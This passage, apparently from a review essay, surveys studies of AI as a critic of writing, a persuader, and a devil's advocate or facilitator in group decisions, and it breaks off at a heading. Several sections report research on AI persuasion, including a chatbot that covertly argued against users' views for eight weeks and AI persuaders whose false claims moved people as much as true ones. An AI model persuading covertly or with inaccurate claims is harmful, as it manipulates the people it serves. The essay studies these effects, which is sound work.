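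*Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with 70 graduate students. Raters scored feedback from an AI model prompted to reason step by step higher than feedback from teachers. Their rubric was based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's way of breaking an argument into parts such as claims, evidence and rebuttals. But the students' essays didn't improve significantly more with either kind of feedback, although a study with about 23 people per group could easily miss a moderate difference.

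Reviews of the wider research don't settle the matter. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, combined studies comparing AI and human feedback. Among the studies on language and writing, about 95% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average result is a poor guide to any particular critic, task or group of writers.

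### Higher scores and sounder reasoning

Feedback from a person and a model together has improved students' revisions more than feedback from a person alone. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course. Teaching assistants commented on the students' essays, either unaided or with AI suggestions that they could accept, edit or dismiss. The students then revised their essays, and the two groups swapped conditions for the second assignment.

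Essays improved more when the teaching assistants had AI suggestions (d = 0.50). The estimated gain was 5 percentage points on the course's grading rubric, or about two more rubric items, after adjusting for weaker first drafts in the AI-assisted condition, among other factors. Unadjusted final-draft scores were closer, at 69% and 67%.

The rubric gave points for economic reasoning rather than style, so polish is unlikely to explain the gain. One item required students to explain that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. When an essay discussed only buyers, the system suggested asking, "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" A student could satisfy this item by working out how a tax affects each side of the market, or by adding a sentence that says both sides pay, even if she couldn't explain why.

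The scoring makes it hard to tell which of these happened. GPT-4o marked the essays with the same rubric and procedure that had produced the suggestions, so a student who followed a suggestion was likely to gain marks even if the suggestion was mistaken. Lu and colleagues had an expert check 60 essays against the rubric, and the model's marks agreed with 84.6% of the expert's 2,100 judgments. That is decent agreement, but it doesn't rule out a bias in favour of essays that followed the suggestions.

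An optional quiz tested the students' understanding of the same concepts. They scored 59% after AI-assisted feedback and 56% after unaided feedback, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for draft quality and other factors. Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice with each concept, since most concepts came up only once in a revision. Some students may also have made the additions requested in the comments without learning much from them.

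The teaching assistants also wrote much more feedback when they had suggestions, averaging 286 words per essay instead of 157, in about the same time. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the amount of feedback rather than its content. That would still help a teacher with many essays to mark.

A 2025 experiment by Kinder and colleagues, summarised by Bühler and colleagues, came closer to measuring the quality of writing separately from the quality of judgment. In it, 269 trainee teachers diagnosed a problem and justified their diagnosis in writing. Some then received ChatGPT's comments on their answer, while the rest all received the same text written by an expert. On the next exercise, those who had received ChatGPT's comments justified their decisions better (d = 0.31), but their decisions were no more accurate. They also wrote longer answers and rated the feedback as more useful.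 The experiment doesn't show how ChatGPT's comments would compare with those of an expert who had read each answer.

Raters can also reward changes that have little to do with reasoning. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked language models to improve argumentative texts. The models mostly merged and reworded existing sentences, often using longer words, and rarely added or removed whole sentences. The larger models made the texts harder to read. Models then rated the revised texts as more persuasive and coherent than the originals. The study tested rewriting rather than critique, and a writer who only receives objections has to revise the text herself. But it shows that a text can score higher with much the same content, as Baumann and colleagues also found when they had a model rewrite conference papers without changing the science. Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which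 length strongly influenced people who judged reviews, and the revised reviews in their own trial were longer.

However, *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that automated feedback improved deeper features such as structure, content and coherence as much as surface features such as spelling (0.31 for both, on a scale similar to Cohen's d). The effects of ChatGPT's feedback were not statistically significant. These improvements also don't guarantee a sound argument, since a well-structured, coherent essay can still rest on a false premise.

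*eRevise+RF* (2025) describes earlier research in which students tried to follow automated feedback on their essays but often didn't improve them substantially. A student told to add more evidence can add evidence that doesn't support the claim.

To judge whether Marta's reasoning had improved, a rater would need to check whether four in five jobs at the industrial park are on the day shift, and whether that answers the point about the last bus. The trials described here mostly scored whole essays or lists of criteria instead. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025), which proposes models that argue with their users, notes that researchers have studied how models affect the way people argue less than how well the models argue.

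### Designers who argued with a dissenting agent

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, a study from August 2026, followed people's ideas through a revision more closely. Forty-five design students each spent 20 to 30 minutes redesigning a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. The researchers had randomly divided them into three groups of 15, which spent the next 15 minutes differently:

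- One group reviewed their own proposals without any guidance.
- A second group worked through written steps for imagining how different people might object.
- The third group received objections from an agent built on GPT-4.1. It spoke for particular groups of residents or city staff, in a confrontational tone, and offered no solutions. Students sorted its first four objections by usefulness and could mark which of their ideas they wanted it to challenge, and then they received four more.

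All the students then revised their proposals:

| | Own review | Written steps | Dissenting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added per person | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Ideas edited per person | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Ideas deleted by the whole group | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| "Made me reconsider what makes a design effective" (out of 7) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| "Changed my design thinking" (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
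| "My proposal meets the goals" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

(The statements in quotation marks paraphrase the survey questions.)

Students who faced the agent edited more of their ideas than those who reviewed their own work, and they reported a larger change in their thinking. Some edits were clearly responses to objections. One student proposed a chatbot that would resolve any question online. After the agent objected that some older people don't use smartphones or computers, the student revised the proposal so that the chatbot would take down the details and pass the person to the city's call centre. In Marta's terms, the student conceded the point and narrowed the claim. Another student deleted two features that gave priority to requests from active users after the agent warned that the site could become a popularity contest.

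The written steps prompted just as much reconsideration as the agent and almost as many edits, so much of the benefit may come from thinking about who would object, which doesn't require an AI. The difference in ideas added between these two groups could easily be chance, and the difference in deletions was four against three, although the paper's abstract reports that students with the agent generated and discarded more ideas. The agent's clearest advantage may be that it raised some concerns that neither of the other groups thought of. No group in the study heard objections from a person.

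The study also does not show that the final proposals were better, because no outside expert or resident rated them. Students with the agent gave themselves the highest ratings for meeting the goals, but the difference could be due to chance. All three groups said the overall direction of their proposals had changed little. Eleven of the 15 students with the agent used the option to shield some of their ideas, including plans to use AI or a chatbot, from further objections. Several said they felt more confident because the agent had tested their ideas, although no real resident had seen them.

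## Persuasion, anchoring and dependence on the critic

The design students edited more of their ideas after an agent raised objections, but an edit doesn't show why someone changed her mind. Suppose Marta is arguing for free buses, a model tells her that the last bus leaves before the late shift ends, and she switches to arguing for more frequent buses. She may have learned something, because the objection exposes a real gap in her case. She may have anchored on the first objection listed, and would have written about lost fare revenue if that had come first. Or she may have deferred to the model because she assumes it knows more about transport than she does.

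Her essay would look the same in each case. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to change one part of the exchange at random and keep the rest the same:

| Reason for changing | What the researchers vary | Sign that it is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a good reason | Whether the argument supports the right answer or a wrong one | People move further when the argument supports the right answer |
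| Anchoring | The order in which people see the arguments | People end up closer to whatever came first |
| Deference | Who people think wrote the argument | The same words move people more under one name than another |

### Changing the name on the argument

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested 1,601 Americans for deference in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Each participant read a message that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

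Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human label, and almost exactly as much as with no label. Both differences could easily be chance, and the data rule out a gap of more than about 3 points between the AI and human labels, so most of the effect came from the text.

That still doesn't mean that readers learned from good reasons. Every message argued in favour, so the experiment couldn't show whether a bad argument would have persuaded them as well. Both labels also described the author as an expert, and people who have often seen a chatbot make mistakes might respond differently.

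The source may matter more for whether people listen at all. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought it came from AI rather than another person. They were also more willing to share it and look for more information. An AI critic might therefore get a fairer hearing than a political opponent making the same point.

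### Arguing for and against common sense

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer to a set of common-sense questions. They paired each of the 100 questions with its correct answer and a wrong one, making 200 question-answer pairs. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o argued against this answer by saying that people in many households share a bedroom.

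People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it or both. With five ratings of each pair in each condition, this came to 3,000 ratings. For comparison, the researchers used 1,000 ratings from an earlier study without any arguments. The average ratings across the two sets of questions were:

| What people read | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
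|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Argument against the answer | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Both arguments | 3.5 | 2.3 |

When people saw no arguments, they rated the correct answers nearly 2 points higher than the wrong ones. The gap shrank to just over 1 point in every other condition, so the arguments made people worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

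Objections lowered the ratings of correct answers by 1.2 points and those of wrong answers by only 0.5, but the wrong answers started closer to the bottom of the scale. Both ratings fell a little over a third of the way to the bottom, so by that measure objections worked about as well against correct answers as against wrong ones. Arguments in favour of correct answers also lowered their ratings slightly. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument that an obvious answer is plausible makes readers wonder whether it is obvious.

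The ratings without arguments came from a different study, so other differences between the two groups of raters may have contributed. Answers with higher initial ratings rose less or fell further, which the researchers call a "strong anchoring effect". But the people who read the arguments hadn't given the initial ratings, so they had no first answer of their own to be anchored to. A scale that stops at 5 would produce much the same pattern without any anchoring.

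### Moral judgments that reversed

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) used questions with no agreed answer. They gave 130 people in Japan two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch version, pulling a switch diverts the trolley towards one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge.

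Participants judged on a six-point scale whether the sacrifice was appropriate. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and judged again. The share who changed sides was 32% in the switch version and 37% in the footbridge version.

Those figures cover the whole sample, which included 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83. The older participants reversed more often than the students (39% to 23% in the switch version and 41% to 32% in the footbridge version), but the difference could be due to chance. The effect of age is also hard to separate from that of experience, because 84% of the students had used a language model before, compared with only 12% of the older participants.

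The experiment can't show that AI caused the reversals. No one received a counterargument from a person, so any well-organised objection might have had the same effect. No one answered twice without an objection in between, and people who find a dilemma hard may change their answer anyway. The experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer just before playing the objection, which may have hinted that they should reconsider.

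Trust in AI didn't predict who changed sides. People who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. In the switch version, people who were less confident in their first answer were also more likely to do so. People seem to have responded more to the argument and their own doubts than to their opinion of AI, which fits the results of Gallegos and colleagues. But the judgment had no right answer to check against, so a reversal could be careful reconsideration or just giving in.

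### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled people, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model arguing for that position, and then rated their agreement again.

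The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The best could win £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The researchers later coached most of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. Compared with a chat about something non-political, the average shifts were:

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
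|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

Participants who initially opposed the position were in much the same situation as someone facing an AI critic. After talking to an AI, 48% of them supported the position, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people.

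The AI models seem to have won by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The groups of persuaders that made more claims changed people's minds more.

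Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with how far people's views moved. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

If critique works the same way, a model that returns fifteen objections will be more convincing than one that returns three, even if the extra twelve are wrong. But longer lists may also overlap less between models, as the reviews of scientific papers suggested. Asking for more objections could therefore increase variety while making each person's judgment worse.

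Most of the persuasion had worn off five to ten months later. Among people who were surveyed again, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

These participants took part in conversations that the researchers had arranged. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

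The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, but only about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

One reason is that the covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Its remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. But users who had more conversations that included these remarks were no more persuaded, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

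Timing probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chatbot had a chance to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was about three times as large as average. Since the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly faded within months, the 21 points would probably have shrunk too.

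Marta's exchange is much closer to the open conversation, because she asks the model to argue against her. Knowing that its case is one-sided may not protect her from being persuaded. The participants changed their minds even though they knew this too and rated the open chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn.

### Why persuasive power is not a measure of quality

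In the same experiment, the open chatbot made supporters of a basic income less supportive and opponents less opposed. If one side was right, some of these people moved away from the truth. But people on both sides may have heard a consideration they had overlooked and ended up with better-supported views. We can't tell from the size of the shift whether their views became better or worse.

When there is a right answer, a more persuasive critic can be worse, because its unsound objections persuade people too. If 60% of a group start out right on a question with two possible answers, a critic that persuades half the group to switch, whether they were right or wrong, lowers accuracy by 10 points. A less persuasive critic that sways only 30% of the people who are wrong and 5% of those who are right raises accuracy by 9 points.

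A critic can also make people less sure of a view they still hold. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which a model was instructed either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could make anyone more confident. Lower confidence improves calibration in people who were overconfident and worsens it in people whose confidence was justified.

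### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

Someone who consults an AI critic every day might learn to anticipate its objections. She might also stop looking for flaws herself because she expects the model to find them.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks they had used AI for. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically, and how much effort activities such as analysing and evaluating had taken compared with working without AI. They also rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

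Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely to when they had more confidence in themselves or in their ability to evaluate the output. Akgun and Toker (2026) point out in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* that general trust in AI was not a significant predictor. General trust also didn't predict who reversed their moral judgments in the study by Tamura and colleagues. It may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully someone will treat a particular answer.

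Some participants had replaced human critics with AI. One used to have other people check his writing over several rounds, but now asked a model for alternative versions and compared them himself. This saved his colleagues time, but he no longer heard the objections that only they would have raised.

The survey can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less, because people may be most confident in AI on easy or routine tasks, which need less critical thought anyway. The results also describe AI use in general better than critique in particular, since only 28% of the examples involved asking for advice, a category that included improving or checking a piece of work.

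The study by Lee and colleagues relies on people's accounts of their own thinking. They noticed that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into the task with putting less effort into thinking critically, especially when they were happy with the answer. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

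### Writing without AI a week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), who recount that experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, measured learning directly. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly assigned some students to a room where they could use AI and the rest to one where they couldn't. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, the students took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI. They hadn't known they would have to do this.

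The students who had been allowed to use AI did better on average:

| Outcome, all without AI except where students learned the topic | Advantage (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight after learning | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| Test a week later | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| Overall essay quality a week later | 0.24 | 0.083 |
| Use of evidence in that essay | 0.35 | 0.018 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if AI access had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The p-values for the later test and overall essay quality are both above that threshold, although both differences favor AI access. The p-value for use of evidence is below it, but graders scored five aspects of the essay, which made it more likely that at least one would have a low p-value by chance. So the experiment provides fairly weak evidence that AI access improved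 students' later unaided writing, and no evidence that it made their writing worse.

The benefit seems to depend on how students used the AI. Most users asked it to explain things, and their later essays scored 0.23 standard deviations above those of students without AI. The 9% of users who used it only to do the work for them scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on the first essay and 0.14 lower on the second. That group probably had fewer than ten students. These students chose to use AI this way, so they may have differed from the others from the start.

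Contractor and Reyes also checked whether AI made the essays more alike and found almost no change in their average similarity. But their measure compares the essays' overall meaning, so it could miss a shift towards the same few arguments.

A single session can't show what months of reliance would do, and the students mainly used AI to explain a topic rather than to criticise their work. Contractor and Reyes describe mixed results from studies of professional work. Programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar software library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. Senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers could learn from the drafts because they already knew how to judge them. If so, the people who most need help finding their own mistakes may learn the least from an AI critic,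 even if it improves their current draft, as it did for the weaker writers in the trial by Jansen and colleagues.

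## AI as the dissenting voice in a group

A group can also put an AI critic in the meeting itself, where everyone reads its objections at the same time. No member then has to be the one who opposes her colleagues. In experiments, models that joined group discussions added arguments and drew out facts but rarely improved the decisions.

### How an AI dissenter takes part

In a private chat, a model replies to every message. In a group, it also has to work out who thinks what and when to speak. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, built a devil's advocate that went through three steps whenever someone posted a message:

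1. It classified the message as analysis, a question or neither, and stayed silent unless it was analysis.
2. It checked whether the message supported the position that the researchers had told it to oppose.
3. If so, it read the whole discussion so far and wrote a sentence or two challenging the person's reasoning.

Suppose three of the four members of a transport committee want free buses. One of the three writes that people without cars can't afford a monthly pass. The model classifies this as analysis in favour of the majority view and posts a question about how she knows that price is what stops them. When the fourth member argues for more frequent buses, the model doesn't respond, because it is designed to argue against the majority and she already does. This design therefore never tests her reasoning, which may be just as weak.

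Other systems speak at fixed intervals. In Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, one component summarised the majority's opinion about every eight messages, and another wrote a polite counterargument, usually as a question. A third compared the new message with earlier ones to avoid repetition. Repetition is a problem for these systems. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, some people decided to ignore their devil's advocate after it had made the same point several times.

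### Challenging the majority or another AI

Chiang and colleagues asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each of eight defendants, the members made their own predictions and then saw one from RiskComp, an AI system the researchers built for the experiment. They discussed the case and predicted again, and the majority's final answer became the group's decision.

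The researchers had deliberately made RiskComp biased by excluding all Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes from its training data. In the cases used for the group task, it was correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. The rest had one of four versions, all using GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The devil's advocate opposed either the group's initial majority or RiskComp's prediction, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout.

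Only the advocate that opposed RiskComp and took part throughout made groups more accurate than groups without an advocate (p = 0.047). Accuracy improved by 0.135 on a standardised scale, which is at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly one more correct decision for every two groups. Opposing the majority had no detectable effect.

This is weak evidence that a devil's advocate should target the AI rather than the majority. Comparing four versions against the control groups gave up to a 19% chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 by luck. A direct comparison of the two targets was inconclusive (p = 0.064).

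The extra accuracy also came mainly from the kinds of cases in RiskComp's training data. The advocate did not reliably stop groups from following RiskComp's wrong predictions about defendants missing from that data. It had RiskComp's predictions but no information about how RiskComp was trained, so it had no particular reason to argue more strongly in those cases.

RiskComp's low accuracy probably helped the advocate. A critic that always objects does best when its target is often wrong, and RiskComp was wrong about 44% of the time on average across the eight cases.

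Groups with the most successful advocate also rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in groups where the advocate opposed RiskComp only at the start. Compared with groups that had no advocate, they rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.82 against 4.41) and wrote about 200 more words. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the constant argument made the discussion less comfortable. A company that chose between these tools by staff preference might well reject the one that worked.

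The researchers suggest that opposing the majority didn't help because GPT-3.5's arguments were unconvincing, or because its challenges undermined people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive version opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp. A stronger model might argue more convincingly, but it could also make people even less confident and less willing to talk.

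### Speaking up for a junior member

The members of those groups had equal status, but in many real meetings the person with doubts is junior to everyone else. Lee, Hwang and colleagues recreated this situation with 48 people in 12 groups of four in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors believed they would decide whether the junior earned a bonus. The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions encouraged seniors to make safe choices and juniors to make ambitious ones, so the junior usually began as the only member who disagreed.

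Every group did one task without AI and the other with a devil's advocate built on GPT-4o. With the AI, juniors' satisfaction rose from 3.92 to 4.68 out of 7 for the process and from 4.08 to 4.96 for the outcome. Seniors' satisfaction also rose, but less. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished, did not change significantly for juniors or seniors.

A longer manuscript, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, reports on 96 people in 24 groups and adds a second kind of AI support. In some groups, the junior could secretly send the AI a message, which the AI then paraphrased and posted as its own opinion. The AI also kept producing its own counterarguments so that the seniors, who didn't know the feature existed, couldn't tell which messages came from the junior.

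This made juniors feel less safe, although the researchers had expected it to protect them. Their average rating for psychological safety was 3.17 out of 7 with the secret messages, compared with 4.25 without AI and 4.08 with the ordinary devil's advocate. They also felt more excluded and less influential. They typed somewhat more, but didn't send more messages.

Interviews suggest a reason. One senior said of the AI's contributions, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior had hoped her opinion would carry more weight if the AI presented it, and she said she felt "a little intimidated" when it didn't. She had watched the group dismiss her view and couldn't defend it as her own. If she had repeated it under her own name, she would have been siding with an AI that everyone was ignoring.

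With the ordinary devil's advocate, some juniors said they no longer felt like the only person who disagreed, and one described the atmosphere as "more fluid". But people didn't send more messages, so the evidence that it opened up the discussion comes from their own reports. Across all conditions, about 80% of final decisions matched what the seniors wanted. Neither task had a right answer, so we can't tell whether the groups should have sided with the juniors more often.

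The two reports probably aren't independent. Juniors with the ordinary devil's advocate have the same average safety rating and standard deviation in both, and several interview quotes are nearly identical. The 48 people are therefore probably half of the 96. If so, the results for juniors come from about 12 people with each kind of AI support.

### Adding arguments that nobody has made

An AI can also broaden a discussion without opposing anyone. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested ArgumentBot in two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and planned analysis published in advance. Across both experiments, 4,397 people in the UK spent ten minutes in groups of four or five discussing whether healthcare should use AI.

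The researchers had already surveyed 66 experts and compiled a list of arguments on both sides. After two, five and eight minutes, ArgumentBot compared the discussion with the list, picked a missing argument at random and asked, "Have you considered...?", with a short explanation. Its name was Alex, and the researchers varied how they labelled it. The average group made this many distinct arguments, not counting the bot's own messages:

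| How the bot appeared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| "Alex" | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| "Alex (Moderator)" | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| "Alex (AI Participant)" | not tested | 16.4 |
| "Alex (AI Moderator)" | not tested | 16.6 |

In the second experiment, only the two moderator labels clearly increased the number of arguments that each person made.

The increase was never more than two arguments per group, and the bot had supplied three, so people may just have repeated or answered what it posted. In one discussion, the bot mentioned that AI can spot rare symptoms, and a participant replied that AI would have much larger databases to draw on. That could count as a new argument or as agreement with the bot. The researchers also counted only arguments on their own list, which was the source of the bot's suggestions. If the bot distracted people from making an argument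 that no expert had thought of, the loss would not have shown up in the count.

Still, choosing at random from the missing arguments has an advantage over asking a model for the best objection. Two groups that had made the same points could get different suggestions, whereas models asked for their main argument tend to give the same one.

Vuk and colleagues also report that ArgumentBot didn't make participation more balanced, but their test could hardly have detected a change. They divided each person's comment count by their group's average and compared the results between conditions. Within any group, those ratios average 1, whether everyone speaks equally or one person does all the talking. In the second experiment, people in all four bot conditions saw less opportunity for members to contribute than people in groups without the bot did.

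In a small 2026 experiment on Dutch climate policy, Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, had an AI speak for someone absent from the discussion. They used a survey of more than 12,000 people to create profiles of typical points of view. After every two and a half minutes of discussion, the model chose a profile whose views nobody had expressed, described that person to the group and argued from their perspective, using evidence from a set of documents. In other sessions, the AI summarised what members agreed on and suggested a compromise.

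One study examined how AI affects group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. Most groups became more moderate when the AI introduced views missing from the discussion. When it looked for common ground instead, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. Participants thought the missing views did more to add new arguments than to ease the pressure to fit in.

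But the experiment involved only 16 students, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. No group talked without AI, so we can't tell whether one version reduced polarization or the other increased it. The result is mainly a reason to test consensus-seeking AI more carefully, since a summary of what a one-sided group agrees on may reinforce its bias.

### Getting people to share what they know

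More arguments help a group only if it uses them well. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this with a hidden-profile task, in which members have to pool what they know. The MIT and Microsoft researchers put 1,475 people into 281 groups and gave each group ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Eldoron was the best choice on the full set of 30 facts, but the facts each member received favoured Myloria.

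The AI in this preregistered experiment was a facilitator, so it didn't argue against anyone. It had no facts of its own. Every 90 seconds, GPT-4o posted a message encouraging people to share information or summarising the pros and cons. Other groups had a human facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, or no help:

| Help that the group received | Groups that chose the best city | Groups whose shared facts favoured the best city |
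|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| Written reminder | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 30% | 47% |
| AI facilitator | 23% | 63% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of the groups with the AI facilitator, compared with 39% of groups without help. The AI was much more likely than the human facilitators to address people directly, for example by pointing out that someone hadn't spoken yet. But the AI facilitator didn't lead to better decisions, and the differences in the first column of the table could easily be due to chance.

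The second column gives the share of groups that would have chosen Eldoron, the right answer, if they had counted the good and bad points they mentioned. Most groups with the AI facilitator had mentioned enough points to get the answer right, but fewer than a quarter chose it. In a statistical model of the choices between Myloria and Eldoron, a point for or against Myloria had 86% more influence than a point for or against Eldoron. Members had arrived preferring Myloria, and sharing more facts did little to change that.

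Those groups needed someone to argue against Myloria, but the facilitator wasn't instructed to do that. In the human experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups whose members disagreed shared more facts and made better choices. A devil's advocate might therefore have helped more than a facilitator in the MIT and Microsoft task, although the researchers didn't test one.

Teams may distrust an AI that has only its own share of the information. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (2025), Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues gave 81 teams a version of the pilot-selection task that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used. Some teams had a GPT-3.5 chatbot that knew every fact about the candidates, and these made more accurate decisions than teams of three people. In other teams, the chatbot replaced the third person and knew only what that person would have known, so it recommended one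 of the wrong candidates. These teams distrusted the chatbot and did no better than the all-human teams.

The distrust was partly justified, since the chatbot's recommendation was wrong. But the chatbot also had facts that the team needed and nobody else had. A human colleague who favours the wrong candidate can still help a group, but people who dismiss an AI's conclusion may also dismiss its information.

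### When the AI changes the outcome without improving agreement

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest study of decisions with real consequences. In it, 879 people in groups of three helped to divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members wrote down how they would split the money among three of the charities, discussed it for five minutes and then wrote down a new split. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donations.

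The first study compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, compared a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one that looked for problems in it, and no facilitator. The one that looked for problems was closer to a dissenter. It most often stepped in because people had agreed too quickly or hadn't given reasons, and it responded with questions.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement, since the median group in the first round already scored 91 out of 100 after its discussion. Agreement is also an odd standard for judging a facilitator that questions hasty agreement, because doing that well may leave people further apart.

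The facilitators did change where some of the money went. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis. With nine charities and two facilitators, they could expect about one of the 18 comparisons to have p < 0.05 by chance, but both of these had p < 0.001.

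Nobody had told the models to favour or oppose any charity. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suspect that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals, which made the proposals seem more legitimate and gave people a number to anchor on. An AI dissenter would have even more opportunity to do this, because its purpose is to draw attention to unpopular proposals. This will sometimes help a group notice a good idea, but it would also promote bad ones.

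Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts don't support this. Messages were spread about as unevenly among group members with a facilitator as without one, and people sent slightly fewer of them (14 per discussion instead of 15). Participants liked this AI even though it had no measurable benefit, while groups in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues were least happy with the AI that made them more accurate.

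### Whether an AI can be an authentic dissenter

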